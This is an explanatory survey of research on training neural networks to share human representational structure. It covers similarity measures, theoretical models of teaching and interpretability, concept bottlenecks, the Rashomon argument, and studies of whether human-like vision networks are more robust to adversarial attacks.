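# Training neural networks to represent the world as people do, as a route to interpretable models

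## What it means for a network to represent the world as people do

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as two brains, two neural networks, or a network and people, organise their internal representations alike. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research by three objectives: measuring the agreement between two systems, bringing their representations into a shared space, and increasing the agreement by changing at least one of them. A network trained or fine-tuned to agree more closely with people is called a human-aligned model. Researchers who build such models hope they will make fewer errors on unfamiliar inputs, adapt more readily to new tasks and be easier for people to understand.

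Interpretability matters for AI safety because nobody can yet tell what a trained system aims at by examining its internals. Developers mostly judge a system by its outputs, but as Sucholutsky and colleagues point out, good test outputs do not settle whether the system will keep behaving well or only appears to behave well when tested. If a network represented the world using concepts people already know, an inspector might find a bad aim more easily.

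Representational alignment differs from AI alignment, which concerns whether a system's aims fit what people want. A thief and a locksmith have much the same concept of a lock but use it for different purposes. Conversely, a system whose representations are unlike people's can still produce exactly the outputs they asked for. Sucholutsky and colleagues treat value alignment as a separate problem and say that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs, though they suggest it could provide a basis for more targeted interventions.

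### A representation as a point in a space

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every input. The activations in one layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The last hidden layer of VGG, an image classifier from 2014, has 4,096 units, so this layer represents each photograph as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a region of the brain in the same way, with one dimension for each neuron.

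An observer can usually learn little from a single coordinate, but more from the distances between points. If photographs of cats lie close together, with dogs nearby and trucks far off, the layer groups things by kind of object. If pictures with green backgrounds lie together whatever they show, it groups them by background color. The full set of distances between pairs of inputs is the layer's similarity structure. Two spaces can have the same similarity structure even if they have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes.

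Similarity makes it possible to compare a network's representation with a person's, because people can say how alike two things seem even though they cannot give coordinates for them. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, base their method on the principle that any measure of similarity over pairs of items implies a representation of those items, even when nobody can observe it directly.

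### What people supply

Similarity judgments are the most common kind of human data. Participants may rate pairs of pictures on a scale, or drag pictures around a screen until the distances look right. In the odd-one-out task, they see three items and pick the one least like the other two, so they don't all have to interpret a rating scale the same way. The largest collection in this literature uses THINGS, a set of images covering 1,854 kinds of nameable object. It contains 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022).

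A feature importance map marks the parts of an image that matter for recognising what it shows. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) takes its maps from two online games. In both, one player uncovers the parts of a picture that seem most informative while a partner tries to name the object as early as possible. The partner is a person in Clicktionary and a neural network in ClickMe. A pixel's importance is the probability that players clicked on it. ClickMe covers 196,499 images and Clicktionary only 200, but Clicktionary's maps are more reliable.

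Brain recordings come mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or from electrodes in monkeys. fMRI tracks blood oxygenation in small blocks of tissue called voxels while a person looks at pictures or reads. Named concepts are labels that people attach to inputs, such as "has a yellow beak" for a photograph of a bird. A concept bottleneck model first predicts labels like these, then computes its answer from them.

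Different kinds of human data can group the same things differently. Kriegeskorte and Kievit compared the dissimilarities between fMRI patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, with people's explicit judgments of dissimilarity. Both separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but only the judgments also strongly separated human from nonhuman and natural from man-made. A network that matches the brain data more closely could therefore match the judgments less well, so "as people do" is incomplete unless we specify which human data we mean.

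### How researchers measure agreement

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets for which the model's odd item matches the human's choice. To get the model's answer, Muttenthaler and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of each pair of items, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. The item left out of the most similar pair is the odd one.

Suppose a network gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.9, cat and candelabra 0.2, and dog and candelabra 0.3. Cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out. Training also needs a probability for each possible choice, usually computed with a softmax, which raises *e* to each similarity and divides each result by the sum of all three, here about 5.03.

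| Pair that stays together | Similarity *s* | *e* to the power *s* | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.49 | candelabra |
| dog, candelabra | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.27 | cat |
| cat, candelabra | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.24 | dog |

The formula gives the seemingly obvious answer a probability of only 0.49 because of the scale of the similarities. At a temperature of 1 they enter the formula unchanged, and since cosines lie between -1 and 1, no triplet could score above about 0.79. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.1 first would raise the 0.49 to more than 0.99. The temperature does not affect accuracy, because the ranking of the pairs stays the same, but it does affect training that rewards high probability for the human answer.

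People sometimes disagree about which object in a triplet is the odd one out, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. The choice is easy for cat, dog and candelabra but harder for knife, table and candelabra. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, the THINGS researchers collected 25 judgments on each of 1,000 triplets and concluded that no model could score above 67.22% (give or take 1.04 points). Guessing gives 33.3%, so a model at 50% is about halfway between chance and the best possible score.

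The second common measure, representational similarity analysis, doesn't require triplets. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it, the researcher records the activity pattern for each stimulus, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns (often one minus their correlation) to fill a square matrix, and correlates that matrix with one from another brain region, a model or a set of judgments. The researcher doesn't have to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used 96 images, half of them animate, which gives 4,560 pairs to compare for each model or region.

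To compare importance maps, Fel and colleagues compute the rank correlation between the human map and the network's saliency map, which shows how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in each pixel. They divide the result by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the human players, so 100% means the network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Low scores need careful interpretation because players tend to click near the centre of a picture. A single average of all the human maps, used for every image, matched people at least as well as half of the 84 networks in the study did.

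Researchers can also compare a network with brain recordings by fitting a linear formula that predicts each voxel's response from the network's activations, then testing it on images left out of the fitting. This can give a very different answer from similarity analysis. Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another with the shares reversed. Regression rates the two as identical because both signals can be recovered from either system, while similarity analysis rates them as very different because signal A dominates the distances in the first and signal B in the second.

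No measure has won general acceptance, and a community event at the CCN conference (2025), a meeting on computational neuroscience, started from the premise that there was little consensus on the best one. At the same conference, Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Rethinking Representational Alignment*, fitted 20 networks to 4.2 million odd-one-out judgments and generated artificial judgments from one of the fitted networks. The standard comparison failed to identify the network that had produced them. A high score after fitting is therefore weak evidence that a network's own representation resembles the human one, and it matters whether a reported score comes from before or after fitting.

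### Correcting a network with human data

The idea of correcting a network with human similarity data goes back to *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016). Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths collected ten similarity ratings for each pair of 120 animal photographs, 71,400 in all, and compared them with the similarities implied by three image classifiers. VGG did best, accounting for 43% of the variation in the ratings. It put zebras next to zebras but missed the major divisions among animals that organised the human judgments. In later terminology, it had fair fine-grained alignment (agreement on distinctions within a category) but too little coarse-grained alignment (agreement on the broad divisions).

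The similarity of two images is normally the sum, over all units, of the product of each unit's activations for the two. Their correction gave each unit a weight in that sum, *s*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ᵢₖ *f*ⱼₖ, where *f*ᵢₖ is the activation of unit *k* for image *i*. They chose the weights by regression on the human ratings, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. On ratings held out from the regression, VGG's figure rose to 84%, and the missing divisions reappeared. When they shuffled the activations as a check, the same procedure explained almost nothing.

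However, the corrected representation did worse on a separate task, sorting photographs into 19 kinds of animal, where the fit of a classifier fell from 0.94 to 0.89. This is an early example of how making a model more human-like or more interpretable can reduce its performance or require extra compute. Peterson and colleagues wondered whether the score fell because a more flexible way of categorising might be less suited to assigning one label per picture.

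Their longer 2017 study extended the work to six sets of pictures, including fruits, furniture and cars. Reweighting nearly doubled the variation explained in every set, but the weights learned on one set did not transfer to others. Those learned on fruits, for example, were of little use for animals. This is a serious limit if the aim is a network that represents the whole world as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues later had more success with the much broader THINGS data, where a linear transformation learned from one set of judgments also improved agreement with two others.

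### What a more human-like network might offer

Peterson and colleagues wanted better tools for psychology. Later work made larger claims about robustness, transfer and interpretability. Robustness is a model's ability to keep its accuracy when the data differ from its training data (a distribution shift) or when someone has slightly altered an input to cause an error (an adversarial example). Transfer is the extent to which what a model learned on one task helps it with another. Researchers often test it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's representations to see what information it can extract from them.

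People use "interpretable" for three separate properties. One is that people can tell what a feature stands for. A feature is a unit or direction in the representation that responds to one kind of input. To study this, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations to split them into many features, few of them active at once. What a feature seems to stand for can depend heavily on which examples people look at. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite neurons in the language model BERT that seemed to encode song titles on one dataset and dates of historical events on another.

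The word can also mean that the model computes its output from named concepts, as a concept bottleneck model does. The designers choose the names, but it is an open question whether each unit encodes only the concept it is named for.

It can also mean that an explanation is faithful, in that it describes the computation that took place. An explanation may be clear and predict every output correctly without being faithful. The survey separates behaviour from representation with the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different procedures. Someone who saw only the lists could describe the wrong procedure and still predict every output.

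Agreement with human similarity judgments does not by itself guarantee any of these properties. Rotating a representation about the origin leaves all the cosine similarities unchanged but makes each unit's activation a mixture of the old ones. A network could therefore match people on every triplet without having a single unit that a person could name. An inspector could still look up which other inputs lie near a puzzling one and find a grouping that makes sense to a person.

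## What theory predicts human-like representations will gain and cost

A network that groups things the way people do should need fewer examples when people teach it a new category. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) formalized this idea in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* by modeling teaching as communication over a noisy channel. Their model gives the amount of teaching saved when student and teacher agree. It also implies that a student who agrees with the teacher half the time needs more teaching than one who almost never agrees.

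### A teacher, a student and a new object

Alice, the teacher, and Bob, the student, know the same *n* objects, but each represents them in a private space. Alice then sees a new object that Bob cannot. She may describe it only by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cup than to the lamp?", so each answer carries one bit.

For each answer, Bob finds the boundary in his space that is equally far from his cup and his lamp. If Alice says the new object is closer to the cup, he discards everything on the lamp's side. He repeats this until only a small region remains, then places the new object there. If he and Alice agree on every comparison, Bob needs at least on the order of *d* log *n* answers, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

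Now suppose they disagree on a share ε of all comparisons. Some answers will make Bob discard the side that contains the object. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a line that flips each bit with probability ε. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, the number of useful bits that each transmitted bit can carry:

*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Bob therefore needs on the order of *d* log *n* / *C* answers.

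| Comparisons on which they agree | Capacity *C* | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Bob learns nothing from Alice's answers at 50% agreement. Her answers are as useful at 10% agreement as at 90%, because if Bob knows that nine in ten are wrong, he can reverse them all.

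A label can be translated into comparisons of this kind. Telling Bob that a picture shows a cat tells him that it belongs nearer the other cats than the dogs. A student who needs fewer comparisons should therefore need fewer labelled examples. Performance in few-shot learning, or learning a new class from a handful of examples, should follow a U-shaped curve, good at both ends and worst at 50% agreement. Robustness to distribution shift should also follow a U-shaped curve, provided the teacher copes with the shift. For adversarial examples, defined as the objects on which teacher and student disagree most, the theory predicts that more agreement always helps.

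The model treats a network's disagreements with people as random, but in real networks they tend to be systematic. VGG, for instance, went wrong mainly on the major divisions among animals, so it would receive a teacher's comparisons with few errors in some cases and many in others. The left side of the U describes only networks that tend to reverse human judgments. A network that groups pictures by background color would agree with people about half the time on most questions about shape, which puts it at the bottom of the curve. Finally, the proof compares the minimum numbers of answers that two students need, up to a constant factor, and a real learner may need far more than its minimum.

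### The test on 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for the U-shaped relationship in 491 published image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured each model's alignment with people on the six picture sets from Peterson and colleagues' longer study, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 participants. They then tested the models' few-shot learning on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of everyday things, with 1 to 80 examples per class.

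They tested robustness on three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that most classifiers mislabel, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, statues and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. The table compares the five most aligned models, the five least aligned and the five closest to the average. Alignment is the Pearson correlation between the model's similarities and people's.

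| Accuracy on | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The most aligned models did best and those with average alignment did worst, and few-shot learning followed the same pattern. However, these raw figures mix alignment with general quality, since accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on the three variants.

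To separate the effect of alignment from that of ordinary ImageNet accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths computed correlations that hold accuracy constant. The coefficients for robustness range from 0.11 to 0.24. All are statistically significant, but even the largest accounts for less than 6% of the remaining variation. They also use the squared distance of a model's alignment from the average, which is the same for a model far below the average as for one equally far above it. The coefficients therefore support the U-shape better than they support the claim that more human-like models are more robust. Alignment was more strongly linked to few-shot learning. It predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example on CIFAR100, though the effect was smaller for pictures of clothing and smallest for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

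The test also matches the theory only loosely. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, but the test measures distance from the models' average score. The 491 models are not independent observations either, because models with the same architecture tend to cluster. All the models in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so part of the left arm of the U may reflect how that family was built. Comparing finished models also cannot show whether raising one model's alignment would improve it. If the U is real, making a poorly aligned model only somewhat more human-like could make it worse, which training experiments can test.

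Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that human representations have to suit the task, a condition that matters for advanced systems. They name protein folding and drug design as areas where a model would do better to match the underlying physical laws.

### When a machine variable and a word share a meaning

None of this establishes whether a person could read the network. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines an interpretable representation as one that lets a machine communicate with a particular person. The person matters because vocabularies differ. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

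Their test is whether a person can transfer the names of their own concepts to the machine's variables. Imagine a set of knobs, one for each concept the person has, such as the color, shape or size of an object. Turning a knob changes that property in the world, and the person watches the machine's variables respond. If one variable responds to the color knob and to nothing else, the person can call it "color". In symbols, each machine variable *M*ⱼ that is supposed to be interpretable must have the form

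*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*H*ₚ₍ⱼ₎, *N*ⱼ)

where *p*(*j*) picks out the one human concept *H* that the variable tracks, μⱼ is the function linking the two, and *N*ⱼ is independent noise. Two conditions apply. With the matching concept held fixed, the variable must stay the same however much the other concepts change. And as the concept increases, the variable must on average either always rise or always fall, so that the person can anticipate what it will do.

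The first condition concerns interventions, so correlations in a dataset cannot establish it. In ordinary photographs, a variable that tracks yellow will look like a good detector of bananas, but it will fail when someone paints a banana green. The second condition rules out a variable that depends on temperature alone but whose readings are shuffled, like a thermometer with its numbers printed in random order. The readings contain all the information about temperature, but nobody could use them to tell hot from cold.

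Both conditions have looser versions. A machine may use a block of variables for a block of concepts, for example by storing an object's position as an angle and a distance, as long as the person can follow the conversion. It may also hold two copies of one concept, such as temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Where human concepts cause one another, the machine's variables must be related in the same way. People know that heating metal changes its color, so a change in the metal's temperature must also change the machine's color variable. According to Marconato and colleagues, a representation that meets the conditions cannot have concept leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information beyond what its name describes.

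The rotated network described earlier can still match people on every triplet, but it fails the first condition. If one unit originally represented size *s* and another represented redness *r*, rotating them by 45 degrees gives (*s* + *r*)/√2 and (*r* − *s*)/√2. Each unit now depends on both size and redness, so neither can be accurately labeled "size" or "redness".

A network can also have nameable units without human-like geometry. Suppose three objects have size and redness values A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). A is closer to B than to C. If a network multiplies size by ten, both of its units still satisfy the two conditions, but A is now 10 away from B and only 2 away from C, so its answer to the triplet flips. Training for one property therefore does not guarantee the other.

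The two could still help each other. A person can often recover a tilted concept by fitting a linear probe, since the information remains in the space, but this can take many labels when the relation between the spaces is unknown. With ℓ yes-or-no concepts and an arbitrary reversible scrambling, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching the two vocabularies may take up to 2^ℓ annotated examples. When each concept already has its own variable, the number is proportional to ℓ. For 20 concepts, that is roughly a million examples compared with a few dozen at most. A network whose geometry already resembles the human one should need a number somewhere in between, because a rotation is a much simpler scrambling than an arbitrary one.

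This account is a definition, so it cannot be false in the way a prediction can, but it could be a poor guide to what people understand. Marconato and colleagues accept that meeting it does not guarantee understanding, since people misread clear explanations when they are inattentive or overloaded, and that an approximate match may be enough. They also say that only user studies can settle whether a person can follow a given conversion. If people worked equally well with variables that violate the two conditions, there would be little reason to require those conditions.

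### The ceiling on named concepts

Agreement with a teacher can reduce the number of examples a student needs, but it cannot put information into a representation that was not there. Nor can any later processing. The data-processing inequality states this as a theorem. Mutual information, written *I*(*Y*; *C*), is the amount by which learning *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, measured in bits. Suppose a model computes concepts *C* from its input *X*, then computes its output *Ŷ* from *C* alone. For a true label *Y*,

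*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

If a model sees only named concepts, its best possible accuracy is the probability of the most likely label given the concepts' values, averaged over those values.

For example, a label might be 1 only if two fair coins both show 1. An unrestricted model sees both coins and can always predict the label. If only the first coin has a name and the model sees only that coin, it can still be right whenever the coin shows 0, because the label must then be 0. When the coin shows 1, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model can only guess. Its best accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

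Bits measure the named coin's contribution more finely than accuracy does. The label is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Knowing the named coin removes all uncertainty in half the cases and leaves a full bit in the other half, so 0.5 bits remain on average. The named coin therefore carries 0.31 of the 0.81 bits. Yet a model that uses only the named coin scores 75%, the same as a model that ignores both coins and always answers 0. The named coin lets a model know when its answer is certain, which accuracy doesn't measure. Accuracy alone can therefore hide both what a concept contributes and what is lost without it.

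The missing 0.5 bits are the information the input holds about the label beyond what the concepts supply, or *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out that concept-based models tacitly assume this quantity is close to zero, and argues that this is rarely true of real concept sets. On a bird-species task, a model limited to 22 named concepts reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%.

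A bottleneck's lower ceiling on accuracy need not matter in every task. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the bottleneck models were about as accurate as standard networks on both tasks studied. With limited data, a bottleneck may even do better, because an unrestricted network can fall far short of its higher ceiling. On the paper's knee X-ray data, one bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the training set to perform similarly to the standard network.

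Adding an unlabelled channel can raise a model's performance ceiling, but the model still has to learn to use the channel. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes an artificial task about robots in which the concept list omits foot shape. Three of the models tested pass extra information from the image to the final step, so they could in principle recover the missing concept. None of the three beat an ordinary network, even with simulated perfect human corrections to the listed concepts. One encoded foot shape but made little use of it.

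Experiments cannot refute the inequality itself, but they can refute the claim that it limits performance in a given case, by showing that a model restricted to strict yes-or-no concept values matches the best unrestricted one. The values must be strictly yes or no. If the named coin's unit can output 0.9 or 0.99 instead of 1, those decimals can encode the second coin's result, and the model can beat 75% without violating the inequality.

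### The argument that interpretability may be free

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that a large set of good models will often contain at least one that people can understand.

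Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the formal version. For a class of models *F*, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a tolerance θ of the best:

{*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*_best) + θ}

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. A larger ratio makes it more likely that a good simple model exists. For example, if 1% of 100,000 complex models are good and 526 simple models are a random sample of them, the chance that all 526 are bad is 0.99⁵²⁶, or about 0.5%, so a good simple model almost certainly exists. If only 0.1% of the complex models are good, the sample would need about 5,200 models for similar confidence.

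Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is artificial, because interpretable models are not scattered evenly among all the others. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a more realistic assumption, that every complex model has a simple one within some small distance δ. If the set of good models is large enough to contain several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a good, simple model. This argument depends heavily on the assumption. Shallow decision trees may approximate any reasonable rule about a patient's age and blood pressure, but we should not expect them to approximate a face recogniser that works on pixels.

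The size of the set of good models depends largely on noise. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that random outcomes make complex models generalise worse, which pushes the modeller toward simpler classes, where a larger share of models perform about equally well. When she tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy maintenance records, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers who could read the simpler model helped find faults in the data. Semenova and colleagues examined 52 public datasets. In every one, as the class of models grew, the best training error first fell and then stayed almost flat while the share of good models shrank.

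However, most of the networks in this literature recognise objects in photographs, where the label is nearly certain given the input. Rudin calls such problems non-noisy, includes computer vision and language among them, and says that the Rashomon effect may not hold there to the same extent. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests testing for the effect by running several different kinds of algorithm and seeing whether they perform alike. On photographs, neural networks perform much better than the others, which makes it less likely that an interpretable model could be just as accurate.

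The coin example shows how the two arguments fit together. If the second coin is visible in the input, the input determines the label, and a model restricted to the first coin loses 25 points of accuracy. If nobody recorded the second coin, the label is noisy and no model can exceed 75%, so the restricted model loses nothing. Predicting from an X-ray whether a patient will need surgery probably lies between these cases, since much of what decides the outcome is not in the image. In the Rashomon argument, the modeller can also choose the concepts, whereas the ceiling applies to a fixed list, so poor accuracy with one list doesn't show that other lists would do poorly.

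The Rashomon argument is hard to refute because a failed search for an accurate, interpretable model may only mean that the search was poor. Breiman gave decision trees a B for prediction, but Rudin replies that Breiman was grading his own 1984 algorithm, which builds trees by rules of thumb and can miss better ones. Researchers can now list every good sparse tree for some datasets. An empty list would refute the argument for that dataset and kind of model, but no comparable list is feasible for large neural networks.

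A network should nevertheless be able to give some concepts their own units without losing accuracy. Rotating its last hidden layer and adjusting the final linear layer to undo the rotation leaves every output unchanged. Semenova and colleagues count models that make identical predictions in different ways as separate members of the Rashomon set, so the set contains all these rotated copies. If a network already represents size and redness along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its units, one of the copies has a separate unit for each. The rotation does not match the remaining units to named concepts, though, and removing those units would bring back the ceiling.

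## Whether existing models that are more human-like are also more robust

Few developers of vision networks try to make them resemble people, but some networks end up more human-like than others. Researchers can therefore measure how closely many published networks agree with people or with monkey brains, and check whether those that agree most are also the hardest to fool. Sucholutsky and Griffiths did this with similarity judgments and unusual photographs, and found only a weak link. Other groups have tested this link with adversarial attacks, brain recordings and pictures designed to make networks disagree.

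### Better classifiers are not more human-like

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested nearly 80 pretrained networks in 2022 and found almost no relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people on odd-one-out triplets (a correlation of 0.099). To check whether the triplet format explained this result, they built other triplets from the official categories of a labelled dataset, with two pictures from one broad class and one from another. On these, ImageNet accuracy correlated with success at 0.70. Better classifiers were better at sorting pictures into a dataset's categories, but no closer to people's looser sense of which things go together.

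Making networks larger or changing their architecture had little effect on how often they agreed with people. The training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, mattered much more. Two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, were trained with slightly different objectives. Both scored about 78% on ImageNet, but one agreed with people on 52.8% of triplets and the other on 45.8%. One large network scored 75.1% on ImageNet but agreed with people on 37.0% of triplets, not far above chance.

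Training data also mattered, most clearly after the researchers fitted a linear transformation to human judgments. Networks that learned from captioned images, such as OpenAI's CLIP, then reached 60% to 61.5%, compared with about 56% for a standard ResNet-50. Scores were similar across captioned datasets of 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap to the 67.22% ceiling.

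They also split the triplets by the idea that seemed to decide the human choice, using a 45-dimensional statistical model of those choices. Networks captured food and animals well, but sports equipment and royal objects poorly. Even on triplets where people's choices were very consistent, networks trained on ImageNet got 10% to 30% wrong, while CLIP made almost no errors.

### Human-likeness and adversarial attacks

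Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether more human-like networks are also harder to attack. They scored 118 image classifiers on the 106 benchmarks in Brain-Score, a public library that measures how closely networks resemble primate vision. Neural benchmarks compare a network with brain recordings, behavioural ones compare it with human responses, and engineering ones measure accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar images. They measured robustness by how often each network still gave the right label under AutoAttack, a set of four attack algorithms. The attacks could change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

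Average neural scores explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average behavioural scores at most 7.1%. Engineering scores explained up to 27%, but they measure a form of robustness, so this is weak evidence about human-likeness. Unlike Sucholutsky and Griffiths, Hoak and colleagues did not hold ordinary accuracy constant, so some of these small percentages may reflect the models' general quality.

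Individual benchmarks varied widely in how well they predicted robustness, and behavioural scores often correlated negatively with it under the two stronger attacks. Several of the best predictors measured whether a network goes by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Their positive correlations suggest that networks that rely on shape, as people mostly do, are harder to fool. Hoak and colleagues, however, describe the trait in their conclusion as a preference for texture. They computed 318 correlations, one for each benchmark at each attack strength, so some would look strong by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the shape result because several related benchmarks agree.

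The sample also lacks some of the most deliberately brain-like networks. AutoAttack could not run on seven networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. Earlier work had reported that these networks were robust, but Hoak and colleagues suggest that the first stage may simply have hidden the gradients, the signals that many attacks follow to find a damaging change.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a clearer link by looking at everything a network would accept as a cat. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed a cat, and repeated this to collect many such images. They then estimated how many dimensions the collection fills:

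*d* = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If ten directions share the variance equally, *d* = 10, and if one direction has nearly all of it, *d* is close to 1. Images in the CIFAR-10 dataset have 3,072 dimensions, one for each color value of each pixel. For photographs of one class, *d* was about 10, but for the images that an ordinary network accepted, it was about 3,060.

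The number of dimensions in the set of images a network accepts as examples of a class helps explain why tiny changes can fool it. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random image to the nearest accepted image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the accepted set grows from a few dimensions to all of them. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher in those whose accepted sets had fewer dimensions. Even in the most robust networks, these sets had far more dimensions than the set of photographs does.

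However, the comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people also recognise cats in sketches and cartoons, not just photographs. The measure is also close to a measure of robustness, since a network that confidently labels noise as a cat is easy to fool almost by definition. Robust networks tend to be less confident even when they are right, so the 90% threshold may be harder for them to reach for reasons unrelated to perception.

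The results for CLIP are harder to dismiss. CLIP was among the networks that agreed best with people on triplets after fitting, yet the images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" filled over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did those it matched to a string of random letters. Agreement with people about ordinary photographs is evidently a weak predictor of how a network handles images unlike these.

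### Does making a network robust make it more human-like?

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. An algorithm searches for small changes to images that fool the network, and the network learns to label the changed images correctly. Since such changes don't fool people, this training might make the network's representation more human-like.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, looked for this effect in recordings from two macaques. They used 100 neurons per animal from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two high-level visual areas, and 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. For each pair of classes, such as boats and planes, they found the direction in a network's or monkey's activity that best separates the two. Each image's position along that direction is its decision variable.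 They then correlated the decision variables of two observers, one class at a time, and corrected for noise. The correlation is high if the boats that look most plane-like to one observer also look most plane-like to the other, and it can be near zero even if both observers are 95% accurate.

| Pairs compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys with each other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
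| 9 adversarially trained networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

After adversarial training, the networks resembled one another more than the two monkeys resembled each other, but the training did not make them more like the monkeys. Some of the similarity among the networks may come from their similar training procedures. Among the 43 ordinary networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated negatively with agreement with the monkeys (−0.70). Two animals and 200 neurons are a small sample, and Qian and colleagues caution that the objects may not have mattered to monkeys as they do to people.

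Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with human judgements. The classifiers still labelled 42% to 62% of images correctly under AutoAttack, with pixel changes of up to 4 steps out of 255. For each pair of networks, an evolutionary search adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one network confidently labelled the picture as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

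The majority choice of the other nine participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, while the four networks matched people on only 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target them. The design partly forces this result. The two networks that each picture targets always disagree, so exactly one of them matches each human answer, and the four scores must average 50%. Individual networks could still score far from 50%, though. When the researchers simulated human answers from one network's own probabilities, that network scored about 86%, but no network came close to that with real human answers.

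A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. These classifiers matched individual participants on 67.3% of choices, while participants matched one another on 81.3%. None of size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack correlated significantly with a classifier's agreement with participants. This is weak evidence that robustness and human-likeness are unrelated in general, because all 17 came from the top of a robustness leaderboard and, with so few models, a correlation must be nearly 0.5 to reach significance. But the result shows that a network can be among the most robust available and still divide pictures into categories differently from people.

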